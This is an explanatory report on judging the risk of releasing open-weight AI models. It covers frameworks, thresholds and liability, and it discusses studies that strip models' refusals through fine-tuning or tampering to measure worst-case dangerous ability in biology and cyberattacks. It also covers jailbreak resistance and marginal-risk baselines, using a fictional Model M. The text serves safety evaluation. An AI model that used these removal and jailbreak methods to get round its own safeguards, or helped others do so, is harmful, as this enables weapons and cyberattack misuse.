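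Tests with the safeguards on are still useful for assessing hosted versions. NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the GLM series, appeared potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But NIST added that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. The jailbreak result therefore shouldn't lower the severity rating of the downloadable version.

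The frameworks also use a different baseline from CJS, whose ratings fall as open-weight models improve. Meta asks whether an outcome was possible with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. For new biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. SB 53 leaves out information only if it is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a general AI model. Under all three, releasing one dangerous open-weight model doesn't make the next one look safer.

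METR's (2025) template for company frameworks includes a duty to protect model weights, but exempts models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. The exemption makes sense, because there is little point in guarding a file when anyone can download a better one. It also means that if Model M's developer publishes a very capable model, other companies following the template have fewer duties to protect their less capable ones. METR's next version of the template draws mainly on the EU Code.

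### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Open-weight developers have had few shared rules about when to release a model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel complain that the decision rests solely on each developer's judgement. They point out that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The White House's voluntary review of powerful models for cyber risk didn't cover open ones in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

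Tse, Galeev and colleagues (November 2026) try to fill this gap in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3. Z.AI therefore helped write rules for its own releases, and it has practical knowledge but also a reason to keep the rules loose. The framework adapts version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, which often assumes that a developer can check users' identities, filter answers and withdraw a model.

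It covers only open-weight models that are close to the most capable models available. For these, the assessor looks at four dimensions.

**Deployment environment** means where and how people use the model. A hosted model runs under its operator's rules, while a downloaded copy of Model M might be run by a clinic, a bank or a fraudster. The developer can't see which, so Tse and colleagues want the tests before release to give earlier warning.

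**Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. This includes criminals, but also a model that misbehaves and a clinic that makes a mistake while adapting one. Tse and colleagues identify four types of malicious or careless user, ranked by what they can do:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They run models as they find them and use published jailbreaks.
- Skilled developers can modify a model on one machine with public tools.
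- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a model fully and build it into a larger system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

How these groups interact matters more than any one of them, because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has modified. An open release reaches all four groups, and the developer can't give the clinic's engineers access without also giving it to the fraudster.

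This argument is weaker for the largest models because of the hardware they require, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. An assessor therefore needs to know Model M's size, and whether anyone offers a modified copy as a service, before estimating how many people can use the model.

**Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible without safeguards. Assessors can judge a hosted model as its operator runs it, with refusals and monitoring, but Tse and colleagues want them to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get from the weights after further training. For Model M, this would be at least the 58.2%, and more if a skilled team could improve its accuracy as well as stop its refusals.

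**Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. Better hospital security and compulsory screening of DNA orders raise it, and open weights can too, because defenders can run the model on their own systems. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, called this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's point seems stronger for the hospital in the Model M case, which may not have the staff to use a new defensive tool.

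In Tse and colleagues' framework, a model crosses the threshold when environment, threat source and capability together "outpace" what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with well-defended hospitals and unacceptable in another. But people in any country can download a publicly released model, so the assessor should probably use the resilience of the less protected places. The framework doesn't score the dimensions separately or add them up, and it doesn't say how to weigh four such different things, so two careful assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

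The result is one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The residual risk is broadly acceptable, both for the released model and for modified versions | Publishes the weights with ordinary documentation and follows what happens |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and by the sites that host models | Restricts or stages the release, for instance by giving access to vetted researchers or hosting the model while it decides |
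| Red | The model crosses a red line for an unacceptable outcome | Suspends the release |

A developer assessing a model for the green zone has to include uncensored copies, so Model M couldn't qualify based on its 1.2%.

In the yellow zone, the usual measures for a hosted model are identity checks, filters and oversight of customers, none of which works once the weights are published. Most of the remaining options involve withholding the weights or delaying their publication. A yellow rating therefore means that, for now, Model M should not be available for anyone to download. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages before publishing the full weights. The framework doesn't specify whether a model must become green before that last step. It should, because a staged release that ends in full publication still lets everyone download the model.

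If a model moves to the red zone after release, Tse and colleagues can suggest only actions by third parties, such as the sites that host copies. An assessor should therefore treat the zone assigned before release as nearly final.

Others have also proposed tiers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base the degree of openness on demonstrated safety and context, and Petropoulos and colleagues would set stricter conditions for more advanced models. Tse and colleagues add a claim about the thresholds themselves, which is the most debatable part of their framework.

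### Does a lower threshold count the same danger twice?

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model as released should cross a threshold at a lower capability than a closed model as deployed. They also want developers to measure the worst that a modified copy can do. An assessor who follows both recommendations might count the loss of safeguards twice, in the measurement and in the threshold.

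Suppose a framework sets its threshold for hosted models at 50% correct dangerous answers. Model M gives 1.2% as released and 58.2% once modified, which is 48.5 times as many. An assessor who has only the 1.2% figure needs a lower threshold, because the model can do more than the test showed. Dividing 50% by 48.5 gives about 1.03%. An assessor who has the 58.2% figure can keep the 50% threshold. Each approach corrects once for the missing refusals, and Model M exceeds the threshold in both.

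Using the 1.03% line with the 58.2% figure would correct for them twice. Almost any open-weight model would then fail, including one whose modified copy answered only 2 of 100 dangerous questions correctly. An assessor also can't calculate the factor of 48.5 without modifying a copy, and after that the lower line is unnecessary.

So the argument fails if its only basis is that people can remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues also give other reasons, which concern likelihood more than ability. The modified Model M answers 58.2% of dangerous requests correctly however many people use it, but the expected harm is greater if more people can misuse it.

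Suppose 20 would-be attackers get past a hosted service's identity checks in a year, and each has a 5% chance of carrying out a serious attack. The expected number of attacks is one (20 × 0.05). If 200 attackers can use a downloaded model, each one's chance would have to fall to 0.5% to keep the expected number at one. This justifies a lower threshold for the downloaded model, without counting the larger number of attackers twice, provided the original threshold assumed a service with identity checks.

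Meta, by contrast, sets its risk levels before counting any safeguards, including an operator's identity checks and bans. The inherent risk therefore already includes the extra 180 attackers. Meta then assesses whether safeguards reduce that risk, and an open-weight model gets little or no credit at that step. Lowering the threshold as well would penalise Model M twice for the same missing controls.

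Another reason, which applies to either kind of framework, is that publication is irreversible. A company that sets the line too high for a hosted model can add a filter or withdraw the model when it discovers the mistake. Model M's developer can't, and people may find ways to get better performance from the weights long after the tests. This justifies a safety margin, but the margin should be stated openly, because readers can't dispute its size if the threshold is lowered without disclosure. For example, if the line were 65%, Model M's measured 58.2% would be below it. An assessor who expected later improvements to add up to 10 percentage points could report that allowance and a possible score of 68.2%, which is above the line.

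Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be, and they allow that it might rise over time if outside researchers find and fix enough problems in open models. Their rule is best read as a warning against applying a hosted model's test results to a downloadable one. A developer that has properly tested a modified copy has already heeded most of it.

### Must a developer count harm done with someone else's modified copy?

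In the EU, a developer that signs the Code of Practice has to consider modified copies when it assesses an open-weight model that poses systemic risk. The Code requires safety measures robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to undo its safeguards. The developer also has to consider how it releases and distributes the model. Anyone who downloads Model M can train it further, so its developer can't meet this requirement by testing only the version it published.

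This is a duty to assess and reduce risk before release. Responsibility for what happens later depends partly on who counts as the model's provider, the AI Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing Model M's safeguards seems to alter its systemic risk a great deal.

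As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A person who removes a model's safeguards would almost never become a provider under this test. Suppose that training the original took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so that the limit is 10²⁶. Removing the safeguards in ten minutes on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the limit.

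The Commission's test suits companies that build substantial new models on old ones, and it spares a clinic that makes small adjustments from a large developer's paperwork. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of danger here, because the most dangerous change is also one of those that need the least computing. Someone who modifies a model may still break criminal law by helping with an attack, and the original developer keeps its duties for the original model. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harm, which is a fair description of the law.

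California's SB 53 leads to a similar result. It covers the risk from a developer's deployment of a model, and it defines deployment to include making the model available for others to modify and copy. The risk assessment of an open release should therefore include harm from modified copies. The law's rules on reporting incidents are less clear. They cover unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but a developer that publishes weights normally permits people to modify them. As with the CVE rules, whether a modification counts as unauthorised might depend on whether the licence forbids harmful uses.

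Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, a developer would be responsible for harm by another person only if its actions were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result, and better design or precautions could reasonably have prevented the harm. An open-weight developer could hardly claim that modification was unforeseeable, because modified copies usually appear within days. It would have a better defence on prevention, because no known safeguard reliably survives modification, though a court could decide that keeping the weights private was a reasonable precaution. The legislation has since changed, but these three conditions are still a sensible way to assess a developer's share of the blame.

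### Model M on several scales

Model M's compliance percentages aren't enough to place it on a developer's framework, because the thresholds describe tasks. Suppose the modified copy can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, work that would take a team of experts more than a month, but still needs a person to choose the targets and run the attack. The ratings depend heavily on whether an earlier open-weight model could already do the same.

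| Scale | An earlier open model can do the same | No other available model or tool can |
|---|---|---|
| CJS | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |
| OpenAI | Probably High | High |
| Meta | High | High, or Critical if the risk can't be reduced |
| Tse and colleagues | Green or yellow | Yellow or red |
| SB 53, for the attack on the hospital | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic |

Model M meets OpenAI's High threshold because it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, but it doesn't meet Critical because a person still directs the attack. If an earlier model offers the same help, OpenAI could argue that Model M isn't High because it removes no *existing* bottleneck for attackers. That argument has some merit, but a developer could make it about every release after the first dangerous one.

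Meta's scale leaves less room for that argument because it compares Model M with a world that has no advanced AI. Model M is still rated High even if it adds nothing to what attackers can already download, and Meta's rules would block an open release until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. Under CJS, the same model scores zero. Both ratings are valid because Meta rates the danger of the ability, while CJS rates what one more source of it adds.

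Tse and colleagues consider both the added risk and the residual risk, so their ratings in the table are the least certain. They regard the added risk as minimal if a model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, which points to green. But green also requires the residual risk from modified copies to be broadly acceptable, and many people would not call this ability acceptable merely because it was already available.

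SB 53 doesn't cover the hospital attack in either case, because a person runs it. Even if no one did, the loss of one hospital's computers for a week probably wouldn't cause 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the same fraudster connected Model M to tools and left it to attack hundreds of hospitals by itself, the law's definition could apply, even though the model's weights and test scores would be the same.

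## How is the worst that a modified model can do measured?

Meta, OpenAI, and Tse and colleagues all want developers to judge a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Model M's developer can do this only through a worst-case evaluation, which means making a modified copy before release and testing how much harm it could help with. The developer has to state the assumed attacker's budget, skill and data, make a copy that no longer refuses requests, and test that copy for dangerous abilities.

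Developers rarely publish measurements of the worst that a modified version of their model can do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing maliciously trained copies before release. For most other models, an outside assessor has to run the tests or rely on results for the released version.

### Why the released version gives only a lower bound

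A model can fail a test of dangerous knowledge because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on long-answer questions about biological threats in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored above 20%, roughly OpenAI's baseline for human experts.

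The zero was a useless lower bound on what someone could get from gpt-oss. Refusals can also hide how fast dangerous ability is growing. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that larger models in Meta's Llama-3 family had more knowledge of dangerous biology, but that with safeguards on, most of them scored about the same as the small ones because they refused nearly everything. A developer that tested only the released versions would have seen almost no difference between a model with 1 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and one with 405 billion.

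The result for a modified copy is also a lower bound on the worst the model can do, since someone with more money or better data might get more out of the same weights. But it is usually much closer to the worst case than the result for the unmodified model.

### Choosing an attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who is an expert in machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data, and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing. They also assumed that the attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit makes sense because anyone who could wouldn't need gpt-oss.

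The fraudster in the Model M case is much weaker. He downloads a copy that someone else has modified and uses it as it is, so testing a copy without refusals is enough to measure what he could do. A well-funded group might train the model to be better at attacks. Wallace and colleagues tested for both, using one version of gpt-oss that simply stopped refusing and others that OpenAI had trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

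OpenAI used its own training methods, which are probably better than most attackers', so its study is more cautious than one using only public tools. But OpenAI had to finish before release, while attackers can keep working on the same weights for years and copy one another's successes.

### What OpenAI found when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

The version trained only to stop refusing had a refusal rate near 0% on unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues then compared the more heavily trained versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. If a modified gpt-oss couldn't beat o3, it was presumably below High as well.

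**Biology.** OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist biology material. It then tested whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory protocols, troubleshoot failed experiments, recall practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, and answer long questions about biological threats.

The trained copy beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. It scored below the expert baseline of 54% on finding mistakes in protocols, even though OpenAI had made extra training data for that task. It generally did better than the other open-weight models tested, which included DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, but several of its leads were small or within the margin of error.

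SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The study's main finding, that gpt-oss stayed below o3, therefore depends on OpenAI's own tests. SecureBio's results don't put gpt-oss at High, but they leave a smaller margin. The margin mattered most in biology, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in that field a month earlier.

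**Cybersecurity.** OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. It held back the professional-level challenges for testing, along with five simulated computer networks that take several steps to attack.

The training made little difference. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Other methods of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss had refused none of the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

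No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. The test can't rank the models when they all score zero, but the result is some evidence of their absolute ability, because OpenAI expects that a security professional could complete all five.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's model card.

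### Weaknesses of the gpt-oss study

In the paper, OpenAI thanks METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for feedback but doesn't describe their criticisms. It lists several reasons why it may have missed the true worst case. Its training dataset was fairly small and included no real-world flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. Its tools were also simple, and it didn't try having one AI agent delegate work to several others, which had given other researchers better results.

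An attacker might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had tried to limit. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that this filtering was ineffective, although other researchers have had more success with filtering. A worst-case evaluation can show whether a developer has kept knowledge out of a model or has only trained the model not to reveal it.

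OpenAI didn't train the other open-weight models for misuse, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which errs on the side of caution when deciding whether to release it but would be a serious flaw in a ranking of the models.

The study is also dated, since its result applies to one model in August 2025 and o3 is no longer a sensible ceiling for a leading open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. The method is still the best published example for developers to follow, provided they use a newer comparison model and harder tests.

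### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The safety gap is the difference between the dangerous help a model gives with its safeguards intact and with them removed. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, built software that estimates it. They multiply two measurements:

*Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge useful for an attack. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests the model answers in a separate set of 1,111 about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

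The tests covered Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-405B, accuracy in biology was 0.85 both before and after modification, while compliance rose from 0.03 to 0.80. Its effective dangerous capability, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance, therefore rose from 2.6% to 68%, a gap of about 65 percentage points.

The table gives the same calculation for several models. It uses the only removal method aimed at making models comply that Dombrowski and colleagues applied to all of them.

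| Model | Original, biology | Modified, biology | Safety gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.1% | 33.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 53.3% | 53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.8% | 64.0% | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.6% | 68.0% | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.7% | 23.0% | −15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 73.5% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.6% | 77.3% | 60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. The overall trend supports this, with two exceptions. Llama-3.3-70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model because its original version already complied with 18% of the biology requests. The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because it already complied with most requests and the modification made it worse.

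The gap widens for different reasons in the two families. In Llama, it widens mostly because the larger modified models contain more knowledge. In Qwen, the larger original models also refuse much more often, so the gap widens even where the modified models are about equally dangerous. The safety gap therefore measures how misleading the released version's score is, not how dangerous the model is. A developer could reduce the gap to zero by releasing the model without any refusals, and the model would be no safer. An assessor should compare the modified version's score with a capability threshold.

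The size of the gap also depends on how well the tester removes the safeguards. With a different method, the modified Llama-3.1-8B complied with 98% of biology requests and reached 72.5%, higher than the 405B model's score in the table. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't produce a good version of the 405B model with that method, partly because of their hardware, so its true worst case is probably well above 68%. The scores therefore don't show that the smaller model is more dangerous.

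The formula gives only a rough estimate, as its creators acknowledge. It assumes that a model that picks the right option on a harmless question would also answer a dangerous one correctly at length. If models are worse at dangerous questions, the estimate is too high. Guessing also inflates the estimate. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and complied with every request would score about 25%.

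Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage from the modification. The method used in the table left Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these tests at 73%, but the quality of its written answers to ordinary trivia questions, as graded by another AI model, fell from 93% to 70%. An attacker needs written answers, so a worst-case evaluation should test those too.

### How to compare models fairly

A model will probably look more dangerous if a team spends a month tampering with it rather than an afternoon. In *TamperBench*, a study of 21 open-weight models by Waterloo and FAR.AI, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem by putting the same amount of effort into every model. They tested nine kinds of tampering on each model, making 40 attempts at each kind with different settings and keeping the most harmful result.

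An attempt to modify a model counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Without such a limit, the search for the most harmful model can end with one that complies with every request but can do very little. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

Harmfulness scores ran from 0 to 1, based on whether a model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model reached more than 0.74. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences, the worst-case scores all fell between 0.86 and 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had scored 0.64 before any tampering, so a high score at release didn't predict a much higher one after modification.

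One model with a defence against tampering appeared to do better, with worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the undefended version's. But even before any tampering, it scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version. Part of this gap came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The model may therefore be less harmful because it knows less, which measuring harmfulness alone would not reveal.

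The same experiments show that a developer who runs only a weak test could publish a score that greatly understates the danger. With one defence, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 for harmfulness after a deliberately limited attack, but every defended model in that experiment scored at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack.

The main tests covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest open models of 2026. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two models above that size. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version under the same kind of attack, so the larger model was no more resistant.

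TamperBench is better at comparing safeguards than at comparing dangers, because two models that both score 0.88 for harmfulness could differ greatly in what they would let someone do. A convincing answer can get a high score even if it is wrong, and the tests don't try to make a model more skilled at attacks, which OpenAI did try with gpt-oss.

### Tests of stronger open models in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests leading models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

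One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 also solved 39.3% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI estimated 32% for another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a subset of those challenges.

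Whether GLM-5.2 refuses a request depends on how malicious it looks. It refused most of 30 requests with an obviously malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit without a stated malicious purpose. The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 also refused no offensive cyber tasks and no biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

GLM-5.2 may have almost no safety gap for exploit development, because the released version already helps with it and removing the safeguards would add little. The ExploitBench score is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an attacker without much money could get from GLM-5.2. The same can't be assumed for biology, where CAISI found that the model refused some sensitive questions.

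CAISI didn't test a copy of the model with its safeguards removed or train the model to be better at attacks. It says that its safeguard results are a lower bound because they measure misuse through prompting alone. CAISI tested the released model carefully, but its test isn't a worst-case evaluation by the standard of the gpt-oss study.

SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, because it refused so consistently. An outsider can't remove a closed model's refusals, so comparing its abilities with those of an open model may require the developer's help. CAISI tested the abilities of the closed models using versions with their outer filters turned off, but the refusals trained into the weights were still active.

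The four evaluations with published details differ in what they cover.

| Evaluation | Tested a copy with safeguards removed? | Tried to increase dangerous ability? | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Assumes a skilled and well-funded attacker |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Yes | No | Separates willingness from knowledge |
| Hossain and colleagues | Yes | No | Gives each model the same effort |
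| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | No | No | Tests a strong recent model on difficult cyber tasks |

Results for the strongest open models also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, the US and UK government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

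The following month, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A judgment about open-weight models in general based on Kimi K3's result would have been wrong within weeks. Two weeks is long enough to test a modified copy, and that would be the best use of the delay.

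GLM-5.3 also complicates the finding that extra cyber training barely helped gpt-oss. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai set out to build a better coding agent and got a model that was also very good at discovering exploits. This is a reason to doubt that a model's cyber ability is more or less fixed at release, especially if a well-funded group gets hold of the weights. It doesn't mean that a criminal could do the same to Kimi K3, because Z.ai has far more resources than most attackers.

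### Model M's safety gap

Modification raises Model M's share of correct dangerous answers from 1.2% to 58.2% (0.97 × 0.60), so its safety gap is 57 percentage points.

This estimate is more reliable than those from the Safety Gap Toolkit, because the 60% accuracy comes from Model M's answers to the dangerous requests themselves. But 58.2% is the worst case only for an attacker who removes the refusals and does nothing else. If a well-funded group could train Model M to be right 75% of the time, the modified score would be 0.97 × 0.75 = 72.8%. The developer should report both figures and say which attacker each one applies to.

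Neither figure is the probability of a successful attack. Suppose attacking the hospital takes six steps, and the fraudster needs a correct answer from Model M at each step, with only one try. If each answer has an independent 58.2% chance of being correct, he succeeds 0.582⁶ = 3.9% of the time. Similarly, in the gpt-oss study, models that could solve many individual puzzles all failed to get through a simulated network without help.

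The attacker's own skill changes this calculation a great deal. A criminal who can already do three of the six steps needs correct answers for only the other three, so his chance of getting them all rises to 0.582³ = 19.7%. He is also more likely to notice when an answer is wrong and ask again. The same modified model could therefore be nearly useless or a considerable help, depending on who uses it.

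A modified model can also do more when it has repeated attempts and software tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching through public code on his own computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a hospital's live network would probably attract attention. A test that allows one attempt per question, with no web access or software tools, leaves out help that an attacker could easily give the model.

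A careless test of Model M could badly underestimate the modified score. If the tester's modified copy still refused half the requests, the score would be 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%. If the modification removed nearly all the refusals but damaged the model so that only 40% of its answers were correct, the score would be 0.97 × 0.40 = 38.8%. Both are below the earlier example threshold of 50%, so the developer might publish the weights, and someone more competent could then reach 58.2%.

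Low effort is therefore a particular problem when the tester wants the model to pass. A developer that reports a low score should also report how many attempts it made, what it spent, how much general ability the modified model lost, and whether the score was still rising when it stopped. There is some reason to trust a score that had levelled off, at least for the methods the developer tried, but if the score was still rising, the developer stopped too early to call it a worst case.

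## How much harm does a release add to what is already possible?

A worst-case evaluation measures how much dangerous help people could get from a modified model, but some of them could have got the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. To calculate it, an assessor must choose a baseline, which is the situation without the new model. Depending on the baseline, Model M adds either more than 57 percentage points of correct dangerous answers or none.

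### The six steps of a marginal risk analysis

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the case for judging open models by their marginal risk. Some of the 25 co-authors worked for Meta or Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, so the group wasn't entirely neutral. They thought that people in the debate were making different assumptions without saying so. One researcher would show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another would reply that the information is already on the internet. To make such disagreements explicit, they propose six steps:

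1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

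Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six of them incomplete. For example, a 2023 study of phishing emails written by language models didn't consider existing defences such as email filters, which can catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. A summary of the work for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an MIT study as "a cautionary tale" about omitting comparisons with closed models and web search. The incomplete studies don't show that open models add risk, though the models may still add some.

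Kapoor and colleagues also analysed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts to depict a specific person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

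The cyber result dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Open-weight models can now develop working exploits for the Chrome browser, so an assessor shouldn't reuse that result for a 2026 release.

Official bodies have adopted the concept of marginal risk with some caution. Bengio and colleagues, whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, present it as one way to assess open-weight models, citing a 2024 US Department of Commerce report on open weights among other sources. But they warn that a release's effect on risk is hard to estimate and that small increases can compound.

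### Four baselines for Model M

Suppose a person using web search can find correct answers to 20% of the dangerous requests in Model M's test. Suppose also that the best closed model complies with 1% of the requests when its safeguards work and 90% when someone has jailbroken it, and that it is correct 80% of the time when it complies. These numbers, like the others for Model M, are fictional.

| Baseline | Correct dangerous answers without Model M | What the modified Model M adds |
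|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20.0% | 38.2 points |
| Best earlier open model, modified | 48.5% | 9.7 points |
| Closed model with its safeguards working | 0.8% | 57.4 points |
| Closed model, jailbroken | 72.0% | −13.8 points |

Compared with Model M's safeguarded version, the figure is 57 points, which is called the safety gap. This gap doesn't measure marginal risk, because nobody had the safeguarded version before the release either.

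Tests of whether a model helps people with weapons or cyberattacks usually compare the model with web search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This is a good baseline for measuring what AI as a whole has added, but it exaggerates what Model M adds, because the fraudster can already download a modified copy of the earlier open model.

**The best modified open model** is the most useful baseline for a developer deciding whether to publish Model M, because the fraudster would probably use that model if Model M stayed private. But the comparison is fair only if the developer tries equally hard to make each model dangerous.

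Comparing an open-weight model with **a closed model that has working safeguards** shows what a government might gain if developers offered models only as hosted services. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work. Looking for vulnerabilities in code is often legitimate, so the operator of a closed model can't always tell an attacker from a defender.

Compared with **a jailbroken closed model**, Model M adds no harm while the jailbreak works, because the fraudster would do better with the jailbreak. But the operator may block it. Suppose the fraudster has a working jailbreak for three months of the year. Model M then adds nothing in those months and 9.7 points in the other nine, for an average of 7.3 points over the year (0.75 × 9.7). Attackers use the best tool they can get at the time, so a realistic baseline should be that tool.

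Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing an open release needs on how the model compares with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive testing for a model that exceeds them, standard tests for one that matches them, and lighter measures for one well below them. The lighter measures could be too lenient, because an open model well below the best closed models could still be the most dangerous one that anyone can use without an operator watching.

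None of these figures measures harm directly. Model M gives 20% more correct answers than the earlier open model (58.2 ÷ 48.5 = 1.2). The fraudster's six-step attack on the hospital needs a correct answer at every step, so his chance of getting all six triples, from 1.3% (0.485⁶) to 3.9% (0.582⁶). If 200 people a year attempted such an attack, Model M would add about five successful attacks a year.

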